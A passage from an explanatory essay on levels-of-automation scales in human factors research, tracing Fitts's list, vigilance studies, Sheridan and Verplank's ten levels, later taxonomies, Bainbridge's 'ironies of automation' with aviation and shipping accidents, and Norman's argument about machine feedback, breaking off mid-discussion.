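# Levels-of-automation scales and why the middle levels are the hardest to design

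## Dividing work between people and machines before the scales (1948–1978)

A level-of-automation scale ranks systems by how much of a task a machine does, or how much authority it has over the task. The levels range from a person doing everything by hand to a machine acting without human direction. Engineers, psychologists and regulators have drawn up such scales for undersea robots, cars, ships, surgical robots and, most recently, AI agents (software that carries out tasks on a user's behalf). At the intermediate levels, a person and a machine share the task. These levels are reputed to be the hardest to design, for reasons that are older than the scales.

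A driver normally steers by watching the road and feeling the forces in the steering wheel. Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, point out that lane-keeping automation may take away those forces while leaving the driver the view of the road. The driver's hands then have little to do, but the driver must still notice when the car starts to drift and take the wheel in time. A level-of-automation scale is an attempt to describe with a single rank how much of the driving the machine does and how much is left to the driver. The rank alone does not specify what the driver needs to see, feel and know to do the remaining share.

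In this literature, automation means having a machine do work that a person used to do or could do. Function allocation means deciding which parts of a task go to people and which go to machines.

### Fitts's list

The best-known early attempt at function allocation came out of air traffic control. In 1950 ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as their editor, began planning research for a new American navigation and traffic-control system. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) described four forms the system might take. It could be fully automatic, with people only building and maintaining the equipment; automatic, with a human monitor who would take over in a breakdown; semi-automatic, with people performing certain critical functions; or controlled mostly by people, with better displays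 and computers to help them. The group meant only to show the range of possibilities, but it distinguished the four forms by the degree of human participation, which is the principle of a scale.

To choose among these forms they compared people with the machines of the day. Their summary has six entries in favour of people and five in favour of machines, and most of them pair off:

| People do better at | Machines do better at |
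|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, with great and smooth force |
| Improvising | Repeating routine work |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Holding information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Reasoning from particular cases to a new principle | Deducing and computing |
| Exercising judgement | Doing many things at once |

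Some of this rested on measurement, such as their observation that the eye can see the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. They rated other entries as "little better than informed opinions" and added that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. Machines have since reduced people's advantage on several entries in the left-hand column.

Updating the entries would not fix the method. Lee and Seppelt object that it divides a job into functions as if they were independent, when in practice they depend on one another. The person is left with an incoherent collection of whatever the engineers found too difficult to automate, a point the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge developed in 1983. The method also assumes that a machine can take over one function without changing the rest of the job. That assumption fails in the lane-keeping car, because the driver who gives up steering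 also loses the feel of the road.

Fitts and colleagues saw part of this trouble. If the machine does the routine work, the person's job is to wait for exceptions. They thought people were bad at this, writing that "men, on the whole, are poor monitors". During long inactivity people grow bored and inattentive, and some fall asleep. An alarm might regain a controller's attention at the moment of failure, but the controller could not decide sensibly without knowing the traffic picture at that moment and for a short time before it. They also worried that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may become less skilled at manual flying. They cited a flight experiment in which the experimenters blindfolded and disoriented pilots. When these pilots could see their instruments again and had to level the aircraft, they took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin moving the controls.

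So Fitts and colleagues proposed the reverse: machines would monitor people and stop them from, say, assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way, with men keeping the traffic moving and mainly automatic equipment guarding against collisions. This arrangement is also intermediate, but it keeps the person active.

The 1951 report was tentative in its doubts about human monitors. It listed the claim that people monitor poorly among the hypotheses that still needed tests. It also conceded that men did monitor electrical substations, and that in special cases a man might be more dependable than a machine. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that submitted the report, expected readers to dispute it. As evidence that people on watch become inattentive, the report cited a series of experiments by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth.

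### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for blips from German submarines. They had extensive training and good reason to care about the result, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The book chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that the Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem. He published his first results in 1948.

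His apparatus, the Clock Test, was a simplified stand-in for the radar screen. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a 6-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface, one step every second. The subject had to report each time the pointer skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in a hundred movements. Some subjects watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

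Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. A break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. Shalev reports that Mackworth also tried two variations on the two-hour watch. In one, subjects also had to listen for a telephone message. They did worse overall, but when the message came after an hour, urging them to try harder, their detection rose sharply. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth told the subjects to expect more signals then. The warning made no difference.

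Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and they have found it many times since. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University of some 75 years of research, sets out three possible causes. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, they may demand stronger evidence before they report one, or they may stop attending to the display, by looking away or thinking of something else. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed their results to stricter demands for evidence, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. The dispute is still open, and it matters to designers because making a signal brighter does little to help someone who is looking elsewhere.

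Two later results are more directly relevant to people who watch automation. The first is that observers detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer. If that carries over from the laboratory, the less often a machine fails, the less likely its watcher is to catch each failure. The second comes from experiments with complex displays, where a signal could come from any of 6 to 36 sources. The decline in detection over several hours was small or absent, although observers still missed plenty of signals throughout. Pilots and drivers also have more to look at than the pointer on a white surface in Mackworth's clock test. His work therefore supports a general distrust of long watches for rare events, but it doesn't show how quickly a driver's attention will fail.

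### Supervisory control

Engineers who worked on remote machines had less choice about making the person a monitor. Radio signals take about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth who moves a mechanical arm there sees the result more than two and a half seconds later. If the operator keeps making corrections based on an old picture, the corrections pile up and the arm swings back and forth. Experimenters at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s found that operators could cope by making a small movement, then stopping until the picture caught up. The time they needed grew in proportion to the number of waits, which is tolerable when the object stays still, but the method doesn't help when a vehicle is about to hit something.

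Undersea vehicles without a cable had a similar difficulty. They must communicate by sound, which travels at only about 1,500 metres a second in water, and an acoustic link carries so little data that pictures arrive slowly. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank tested one remedy in simulation, a "predictor" display superimposed on slow video or sonar images. It gave good manual control where control was otherwise practically impossible.

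The other remedy was to put a computer on the remote machine to make the quick corrections. In this arrangement, called supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine, watches it work and steps in when needed. Thomas Sheridan's laboratory at MIT had a working example in the late 1970s, a mechanical arm that could take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the gripper on the nut, recorded the position and pressed a button. The arm then gripped, made half a turn and pulled. Resistance above a set force meant the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. Once the nut came free, the arm dropped it in a box and returned control to the operator.

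The operator could also take over partway through by pulling on the control stick. But by then the stick and the arm were usually in different positions, so the engineers had to program a separate transition state to handle the mismatch. Sheridan's group distinguished between sharing control, where person and computer work on the same task at the same time, and trading it, where one hands the task to the other. The mismatch between stick and arm was a problem of trading. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 review of the field, included a ten-step list of ways to divide decisions between a person and a computer. Most later scales descend from that list.

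Supervision spread well beyond the sea and the Moon. By 1970 Sheridan was describing a general shift from active to supervisory control, which included factories, power stations and cockpits. The operator of a lunar arm supervises because distance rules out anything better, but a pilot or driver sits at the controls and could do the task directly. Making that person a supervisor is therefore a design decision that needs its own justification.

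### Autonomy and the person out of the loop

The arm with the nut also shows why the word "autonomy" causes confusion. In its plain sense, autonomy is a system's capacity to act without a person's direction, and the arm has it for about a minute and for one kind of job. Lee and Seppelt use the word more narrowly, for the degree to which automation acts without the operator's knowledge or chance to intervene. By their definition, a system that waits for consent has less autonomy than one that starts by itself, even if both then do the same work. They use "authority" for the power of automation to amplify what an operator does or to override other agents.

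A person supervising a machine needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Fitts and colleagues had this in mind when they insisted that people know the traffic picture before an emergency. People who have been watching a machine are slower and worse at taking over than people who have been doing the task, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

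Boredom is only one of its causes. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its satellite positioning signal failed and the navigation system switched to estimating position from speed and heading. According to Lee and Seppelt, the crew trusted an electronic chart that kept showing the ship on course for more than 24 hours, and they disregarded lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water. The chart combined several sources of data into a single position and didn't show how good those data were. The crew might have caught the error if they had been more alert or had a better display.

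### Four claims about the middle levels

Four claims about the intermediate levels often travel together, and they call for different evidence.

The middle levels raise engineering problems that a hand tool does not. The designer has to decide what the person and the machine each do, what information they must exchange, and how control passes between them, all for a person whose attention varies. But a machine with nobody to fall back on must handle every exception by itself, and designing one may be harder still. Whether the middle levels are the hardest to design depends partly on whether one counts problems of coordination between person and machine or problems of the machine's competence.

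Only accident rates under comparable conditions could show that the middle levels are the most dangerous. Difficulty of design is weak evidence of danger, since a team that takes the difficulty seriously may build a safe system, and a system that was easy to build may kill people because nobody thought about the handover.

The advice to skip the middle levels is sound only if those levels are dangerous, a higher level is achievable, and manual control is good enough in the meantime. A person can believe that partial automation is risky and still reject the advice because nothing better exists yet.

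Others hold that the middle levels should be the goal. David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, argues that the central difficulty is making a machine work among people, rather than making it independent of them. On that view, full autonomy is not the natural endpoint of automation, and the middle levels could be both the hardest to build and the most worth building.

The evidence from before 1978 gives good reason to worry about one intermediate arrangement, in which a person sits idle and waits for an automatic system to fail. It gives much less reason to worry about the arrangement that Fitts and colleagues preferred, in which the person stays busy with the work and a machine monitors them, although both belong to the middle of any scale.

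## How the scales were built, from ten steps to four stages (1978–2000)

The ten-step list is a small part of Sheridan and Verplank's 188-page technical review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, which reports work done from March 1977 to June 1978. The review also covers sensors, mechanical arms, acoustic links, programming languages and operator performance. Ranking machines by degree of automation was already an old idea, and *A literature review on the levels of automation during the years* traces such rankings back to the end of the 1950s.

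The undersea setting explains much about the list. Human divers were close to the limits of depth and skill, beyond which the work became dangerous and expensive. A machine built to repeat one fixed routine could do some of the jobs, but many were different each time. Sheridan and Verplank set aside the appealing idea of sending a fully autonomous robot because nobody had one yet. Their MIT group recommended adding modest computer help to remotely operated arms and leaving the planning and larger decisions to people. The machines they wanted to build in the near future therefore belonged in the middle of the list. The group also expected that as computers took over some of the operator's functions, the demands on the operator's remaining functions would grow. In his later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan presents the list as a reply to the common notion that a system was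 either automated or not, and says it was never meant as design guidance.

### The ten levels

The original list ran to three pages, because it spelled out what the person and the computer each do at every level. Later authors usually print a condensed form. The best-known rewording comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase, the two versions compare as follows:

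| Level | 1978 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | The computer gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow | The computer narrows the options to a few |
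| 4 | The computer chooses an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer chooses an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | The computer allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts |
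| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The computer acts, then always reports |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The computer acts and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if it decides the person should know | The computer acts and reports only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides whether the job should be done, does it if so, and reports only if it decides the person should know | The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

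The two versions differ most at level 1, where the 1978 wording already includes a computer. In *Superman*, Brooks and Sheridan (1979) reported on the MIT arm that could take a nut off a bolt. Its operator planned the job and a computer carried out the plan, so the arm fits level 1 as Sheridan and Verplank first worded it. The arm is hard to place under the 2000 wording. It offers no options and suggests nothing, which rules out levels 2 to 4, but it gives help by working by itself for a minute, so it doesn't fit level 1 either. PetroWiki, an online reference work for petroleum engineers, prints a revised list that keeps the older sense. At its level 1, a person does the whole task except for the actual operation, which a machine performs.

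Smaller changes at other levels also matter. At level 3, the computer recommends one option in the 1978 scale but only shortens the list of options in the 2000 scale. At level 6, the person's "plenty of time" to stop the action became a restricted time. At level 10, the computer may still tell the person about the action in the 1978 scale, but in the 2000 scale it ignores the person altogether.

*Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article for air traffic controllers and pilots, gives another version, with nine steps. The computer puts the options in order of priority at level 3 and ignores the person at level 9, the top level. A reference to "level 9" is therefore ambiguous without the version. Approval stayed at level 5 and veto at level 6 in every version.

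### Closing a valve on the seabed

An invented case shows what the levels mean in practice. Pressure drops in a pipeline three kilometres below a ship, and an undersea vehicle with a mechanical arm is nearby. Closing valve A would shut off only the leaking line, closing valve B would shut off two lines, and closing valve C would shut off the whole field. The operator on the ship has pressure readings, a slow camera picture and an acoustic link to the vehicle.

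At level 1 of the 1978 scale, the operator studies the readings, chooses valve A and guides the gripper to its handle. The computer then turns the handle until the resistance reaches a limit the operator has set.

At level 3 the computer lists the three valves with what each would shut off, and recommends A. The operator may know something that the computer doesn't, for instance that valve A jammed last year, and choose B instead. The operator then commands the arm. (With the 2000 wording, the computer would merely strike C off the list.)

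At level 5 the computer chooses valve A and shows its choice on the operator's screen. The arm stays still until the operator approves.

At level 7 the arm closes valve A and reports afterwards. An operator who disagrees can only order the arm to reopen the valve, and by then a wrong closure may already have caused damage.

At level 10 the computer also decides whether to act on the drop in pressure. It may close a valve or leave all three open, and in the 1978 version it tells the operator only if its rules call for a report.

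At level 5 the machine acts only if the operator approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes in time. The computer, the arm and the choice of valve can be the same at both levels, but the outcome differs if the operator has left the room or the acoustic link has failed. At level 5 the valve then stays open and the leak continues, while at level 6 the arm closes the valve the computer picked, even if it is the wrong one. A designer choosing between the two levels therefore has to ask which mistake would do more harm, an unstopped leak or a needless closure.

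The veto also has to be physically possible. Sound takes about two seconds to travel three kilometres through water. If the vehicle waits ten seconds after sending its notice from that depth, the notice and the veto each spend two seconds in transit, which leaves the operator six. If the vehicle waits *T* seconds at a distance *d*, and sound travels at speed *c*, the operator has *T* − 2*d*/*c* seconds to read the notice, look at the evidence and decide. With a four-second wait at this depth, the operator would have no time at all. The designer could still truthfully say that the system offers a veto, and it would count as level 6 in the 2000 version, but it would not meet the 1978 requirement of plenty of time.

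### Several variables on one line

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe the 1978 list as a way of assigning five functions to the person or the computer: "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells". The computer gets the options, for example, or the person approves the action. These functions do not all change together. In the 1978 wording, the steps up the list change different things:

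- From 1 to 2, who works out the options.
- From 2 to 4, who chooses among them, with the computer advising at level 3 and choosing at level 4.
- From 4 to 5, who carries out the action.
- From 5 to 6, whether the person's silence stops the action or permits it.
- From 6 to 7, whether the person hears before the action or after it.
- From 7 to 9, who decides whether the person hears about it at all.
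- From 9 to 10, who decides that there is a job to do.

So the list puts several variables on one line, and a rough count shows how many combinations that leaves out. Suppose either the person or the computer can do each of three tasks (working out the options, choosing one and acting on it). Suppose also that consent can take three forms (approval, veto or none) and reporting can take three (always, on request, or when the computer decides). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3, or 72 combinations. Many make no sense, since a person who acts by hand has no need to approve a computer's action, but some are ordinary. For example, an operator might choose the valve, leave the arm to close it, and receive a report only on request. This system belongs near the bottom of the list based on who decides, but at level 8 based on how the computer reports.

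The list also has no step for a machine that makes a person stronger or more precise without deciding anything. Sheridan's group recognised this kind of help in a separate classification. When the operator and computer share control, the computer may relieve the operator by making the work easier, or extend what the operator can do, as a powered arm does when it lets the operator turn a stiff valve. The computer may also replace an operator who hands over control, or stand by as a backup while the operator keeps control.

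The level numbers are ranks, so they don't measure how far apart the levels are. The step from 4 to 5 puts a moving arm under the computer's control, while the step from 8 to 9 changes a rule about reports. Each step raises the level by one, but the two changes need not be equal in size or risk. Averages are therefore misleading. If an undersea vehicle steers itself at level 8 and its operator works the arm with level 2 help, the average is 5, but no part of the system works at level 5, where a person approves an action before the computer carries it out.

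The order of the levels also doesn't determine how much control a person has. An operator who can stop the arm at any moment has more control than one whose veto comes too late, even though both systems may be at level 6. Shneiderman (2020) proposes rating human control separately from automation, so that a system can score high on both.

A system may also move between levels while it works. Sheridan distinguishes adaptive automation, which changes its behaviour in response to measurements such as altitude or traffic density, from adaptable automation, which a person resets. The valve system might normally wait for approval but switch to a timed veto when pressure falls fast. This could help an overloaded operator, but the designer would have to decide how long the machine waits before it takes control. If the system switches according to workload, it also needs a quick and reliable way to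 measure it. The operator must know which rule is in force, because silence prevents the action under the approval rule but allows it under the timed veto.

### Ten levels built from four functions

Kaber and Endsley wanted a scheme that would serve factories, air traffic control and aircraft piloting as well as work with remote arms. In all of these, people pursue several goals at once, tasks compete for their attention and time is short. They proposed to consider the abilities of both the operator and the computer, during normal operation and during failures, and to keep the operator involved, rather than leave the operator whatever the computer could not do.

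Their taxonomy starts from four functions. Monitoring means scanning displays to perceive the state of the system. Generating means working out options or strategies, selecting means deciding on one of them, and implementing means carrying it out. Each function goes to the human, to the computer or to both:

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
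| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
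| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The MIT arm now clearly belongs under batch processing. The valve system at level 3 of the 1978 list is close to decision support if the arm closes the valve automatically after the operator chooses. It is a rigid system if the operator must pick either A or B from the computer's list and cannot add valve C.

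The table shows that a higher level does not always mean more automation. From batch processing (level 3) to shared control (level 4), the computer starts helping to generate options, but the human again helps to implement them. In the rigid system (level 7), the human alone selects the option, a task shared with the computer at level 6. In automated decision making (level 8), the human again helps to generate options. If the computer gets no points for a function the human performs alone, one for a shared function and two for a function it performs alone, the ten levels score 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Levels 3 and 4 tie, as do levels 6 and 7. This scoring assumes that the four functions matter equally, which is doubtful, but any other order also depends on a judgement about which functions matter more.

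Four functions, each assigned in one of three ways, give 81 possible combinations, so these ten levels are also a selection. They differ very little in monitoring, which the operator and computer share at every level from 2 to 9. "Both" can describe either a computer that sounds one alarm or one that watches a hundred sensors while the operator glances at a summary. The taxonomy has no column for reporting or for the time allowed for a veto, so the contrast between levels 5 and 6 of the 1978 list is harder to see.

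The taxonomy let experimenters vary the level of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared the levels on a simulated control task and found, among other things, that people benefited most from automated implementation as long as the automation worked.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated the functions further by letting each have its own level of automation. They started from a simplified account of how people process information, in which a person takes in information, works out what it means, decides what to do and does it. A machine can take over part or all of each stage.

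Information acquisition covers sensing and gathering data. In the valve system, the operator might aim the camera and call up each pressure reading by hand, or a computer might aim the camera, collect every reading and display only those its program classifies as relevant.

Information analysis means drawing conclusions from the data. A computer might project the pressure curve a few minutes ahead, or go further and identify where the pipe is leaking. Verplank's predictor display, which helped operators cope with delayed pictures, automated part of this stage without choosing any action for them.

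The ten-level scale from 2000 applies to the decision and action selection stage. Action implementation covers the physical work of closing the valve. Parasuraman and colleagues treat automation at each stage as a range from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system's profile is its position on each of the four ranges.

The stages correspond only roughly to the functions of the 1997 taxonomy. The decision stage includes both generating and selecting options, and monitoring covers acquisition and some analysis. The four-stage model therefore describes in more detail what happens before anyone considers an action. That matters for the valve, because an operator can hardly judge whether to close A without knowing where the leak is.

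Two designs for the valve system show what a single number hides:

| Stage | Design with automatic diagnosis | Design with human diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | High: the computer aims the camera, collects the readings and filters them | Low: the operator aims the camera and calls up the readings |
| Analysis | High: the computer locates the leak | Low: the operator locates the leak and enters its position |
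| Decision | Level 5: the computer chooses a valve and asks for approval | Level 5: the computer chooses a valve and asks for approval |
| Implementation | High: the arm closes the valve by itself | High: the arm closes the valve by itself |

Both designs are at level 5 on the ten-step list, because in each the computer proposes valve A and the arm moves only after the operator approves. But when the operator has located the leak, approval means comparing the proposed valve with a position the operator already knows. With automatic diagnosis, the operator sees a proposal based on readings the computer has selected and interpreted. If the computer has located the leak on the wrong line, the proposal may still look sensible. The operator could catch the mistake only by checking the raw readings, and the computer may have filtered out the ones that matter.

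Averaging the four stages would not solve the problem, because a system with high automation in the first two stages and low automation in the last two could get the same average as one with the reverse. The first system would tell the operator where the leak is and leave the operator to choose and close a valve. With the second, the operator would have to find the leak, and the system would then choose a valve and close it.

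### Choosing a profile

The 1978 list described possible designs. Parasuraman and colleagues went further in 2000, offering their model as "an objective basis for deciding which system functions should be automated" and to what extent.

Parasuraman (2000), in *Designing automation for human use*, sets out the criteria. The main ones concern the effects on the person:

- **Mental workload:** does the automation reduce the effort the task demands, or does it add work such as setting up and checking the machine?
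- **Situation awareness:** does the person still follow events well enough to step in?
- **Complacency:** does the person check the machine less often than its real failure rate warrants?
- **Skill degradation:** can the person still do the task after a long period of leaving it to the machine?

Secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is, what risks follow from its decisions and actions, and how easily it integrates with the rest of the system. A designer can try a level at each stage, consider how it affects the operator, adjust it, and then apply these criteria.

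For the valve, automatic diagnosis would probably lower the operator's workload, especially if several alarms arrived at once. It might also improve situation awareness, since a computer can compare more readings than a person can. The danger is the rare wrong diagnosis. If the vehicle reports one leak a month and mislocates one in 200, an operator would encounter a wrong diagnosis about once in 17 years. Few people would keep checking the raw readings when errors are that rare, and an operator who never locates leaks by hand may be unable to do it when needed. Human diagnosis preserves practice and knowledge, but it is slow over an acoustic link, and operators mislocate leaks too.

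The choice could depend on the consequences of a mistake. If closing the wrong valve only interrupts production for an hour, automatic diagnosis with one approval may be good enough. If it could burst another pipe, the designer might have the operator locate the leak independently before seeing the computer's answer. That would take longer, so it is a poor choice if the leak grows quickly.

The criteria therefore give a designer a sensible list of things to check, but calling them an "objective basis" overstates what they provide. They include no numerical way to weigh time saved against skill lost, or a lighter workload against a greater chance of missing a wrong diagnosis. Parasuraman himself reviewed mathematical and computer models that might provide one, and wrote that future research needed to integrate them with the qualitative approach. Without such models, two competent teams could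 apply the same criteria to the same valve and choose different profiles.

The stages are also less separate than the model implies. If only valve A can isolate the leaking line, a computer that reports "leak on line A" leaves the operator almost no choice of action, even though the designer has automated only the analysis. The decision scale also overlaps with implementation, because from level 5 upwards it specifies that the computer carries out the action. A designer who chooses level 7 for decisions therefore cannot leave the operator to close the valve by hand.

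## Why partial automation leaves people the harder tasks (1983–1997)

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) had already described problems with workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill, the four main criteria that Parasuraman set out in 2000. She wrote mainly about continuous industrial processes, with some examples from cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what people expect. People expect an advanced control system to make its operator less important, but she argued that the operator's contribution may become more crucial.

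### What the designer leaves behind

Her argument starts with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and tries to remove the operator from the system. The designer automates every task he or she can work out how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks may not be ones people do well, and the designer may have given little thought to helping people do them. Fitts's list was at least meant to match tasks to human strengths.

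In practice the operator keeps two duties: watching the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced. Taking over means steadying the process by hand while finding out what is wrong with it. The usual actions may not work, because the process is probably faulty. The operator therefore needs more skill and less other work than average. But the automation has removed the daily practice that maintained the skill, and the operator takes over without a detailed picture of the plant.

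Bainbridge called the task of monitoring an automated decision-maker impossible. A company installs a computer because it can make certain decisions faster than a person, using more variables, so the operator can't check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if the company automated them because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no sound basis for that judgement either.

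That doesn't hold in general, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. An operator doesn't need to repeat a computer's calculations to see that a tank is overflowing. The argument is strongest where a bad decision looks normal until it is too late to correct.

### Five ways to fall out of the loop

Bainbridge observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They built up predictions and decisions they could use later, which is more than a memory of the current readings. Someone who has only been watching and must suddenly act has lost situation awareness, because they have had no such time to prepare.

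A China Airlines Boeing 747 came close to crashing this way in February 1985. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the flight. At 41,000 feet over the Pacific, the outer right engine lost power and the uneven thrust began to pull the aircraft to the right. The autopilot could correct with control surfaces on the wings but not with the rudder, so it turned the control wheel further and further to the left. The captain left it engaged for 3 minutes and 40 seconds while he attended to the engine and then to the falling airspeed. He wasn't holding the wheel and didn't notice its position. By the time he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right. It dived into cloud, and he stabilised it at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

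The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also considered boredom and fatigue, since it was after two in the morning in Taiwan, but concluded that he had been alert to the engine trouble as it developed. So a person can be alert and working on a real emergency, and still lose track of the variable that the automation is controlling.

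Skills decay over months and years. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while inexperienced ones made the output swing around the target. Without practice, people lose the fine judgement of how much to do and when. A formerly experienced operator may then have to wait for the result of each action, and can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy control. Knowledge of the plant fades as well. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

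Strauch's 2017 tribute to Bainbridge, which borrows her title *Ironies of Automation*, describes a cruise ship that swung in the way she had predicted. The captain and his deputy had given the automatic navigation system the wrong sea conditions and then raised its steering limit, partly to silence alarms. They left the bridge to the second mate, who saw the ship making large turns and took manual control. His corrections made the turns worse, the ship heeled 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured. Investigators pointed to inadequate training on the navigation system, and the mate may never have had the skill to begin with, so the accident isn't clear evidence of skill decay.

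Strauch's account of a 1994 airliner crash near Columbus, Ohio, shows that automation can also hide a skill that was weak from the start. The captain had trouble with instrument approaches on two qualifying flight tests and failed both before passing each on the second attempt. He usually let the autopilot fly such approaches, but on that aircraft it controlled the flight path and left the airspeed to the pilot. For at least 90 days before the crash, he had flown in weather that let him see outside. On a snowy night without those visual cues, the autopilot held the path while he let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled.

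The third mechanism is complacency. Bainbridge wrote that operators will not watch automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Lee and Seppelt add that trust grows while automation performs well and adjusts only gradually when its performance changes.

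Mackworth's work had shown that people are bad at watching for rare events, so Bainbridge assigned that job to automatic alarms, then asked who would notice if an alarm failed. An alarm that is nearly always silent gives operators almost no sign that it has stopped working. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on take-off at Detroit with its flaps and slats set wrongly. The automatic system that should have warned the crew had also failed, according to slides by SA Technologies, and the crew knew of neither problem.

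Complacency is hard to prove from an accident, though. If a machine fails once in ten years, a sensible person with other work will rarely check it and will sometimes miss the failure. To call that person complacent, an investigator would need to know how often someone with the same duties should have checked.

Confusion about modes became more common as cockpit computers gained functions. A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with a given input. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the computer holds the chosen speed by lowering the nose. A pilot could select it by pulling the altitude knob, but the aircraft also entered it if a pilot chose a lower altitude while within 200 feet of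 the altitude set earlier. Sarter and Woods infer that the Bangalore pilot did this without realising how close he was to the earlier altitude. The crew discovered the mode 10 seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover.

Displays could add to the confusion. On one aircraft, pilots entered both rate of descent and angle of descent in the same window, where 2,500 feet per minute and 2.5 degrees looked almost alike. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree slope is a descent of about 620 feet per minute, about a quarter of the 2,500. SA Technologies lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 at Strasbourg as a possible mode error involving an entered descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

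Pilots who know the modes can still lose track of them. Sarter and Woods put 20 airline pilots in a simulator and made them abandon a take-off. Thirteen didn't realise the automatic throttle was controlling the engines, so they didn't disconnect it. Some could explain the settings correctly afterwards, which suggests they had the knowledge but couldn't use it in time. Only four managed the automation without error, and one of those said he was just following procedure.

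Finally, partial automation can add work when people are already busy. Wiener, in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, found that automated cockpits demanded less physical work but a great deal of planning, choosing and monitoring. He used the phrase "clumsy automation" for equipment that makes the easy parts of a job easier and the hard parts harder. Lee and Seppelt give the flight management computer as an example. It reduces the crew's work during level cruise, when they have little to do, but before landing they may have to program it while talking to controllers and preparing the aircraft.

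The same thing can happen to a whole crew. Automation has let some cargo ships sail with 8 to 12 people, where 40 years earlier they needed 30 to 40. A crew that small may be enough on the open ocean but not in port. In an emergency, the extra work can come within seconds. When ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic in 2009, several speed and stall alarms sounded together and hindered the pilots' attempts to find the cause, according to Strauch. The aircraft crashed into the ocean, killing everyone on board.

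### Norman's rival diagnosis

In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, accepted most of this evidence but drew a different conclusion. He argued that the problem was too little feedback from the machines to the people in charge, not too much automation. He prepared the paper for a Royal Society meeting in 1989, and the society published it in 1990.

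Donald Norman asked the reader to imagine a captain who hands control to an autopilot, and another who hands it to the first officer. For the captain, both flights are automatic. If an engine slowly loses power, the autopilot silently compensates until it no longer can. A first officer would probably mention having to turn the wheel further and further, so the captain would learn of the problem while there was still time to act.

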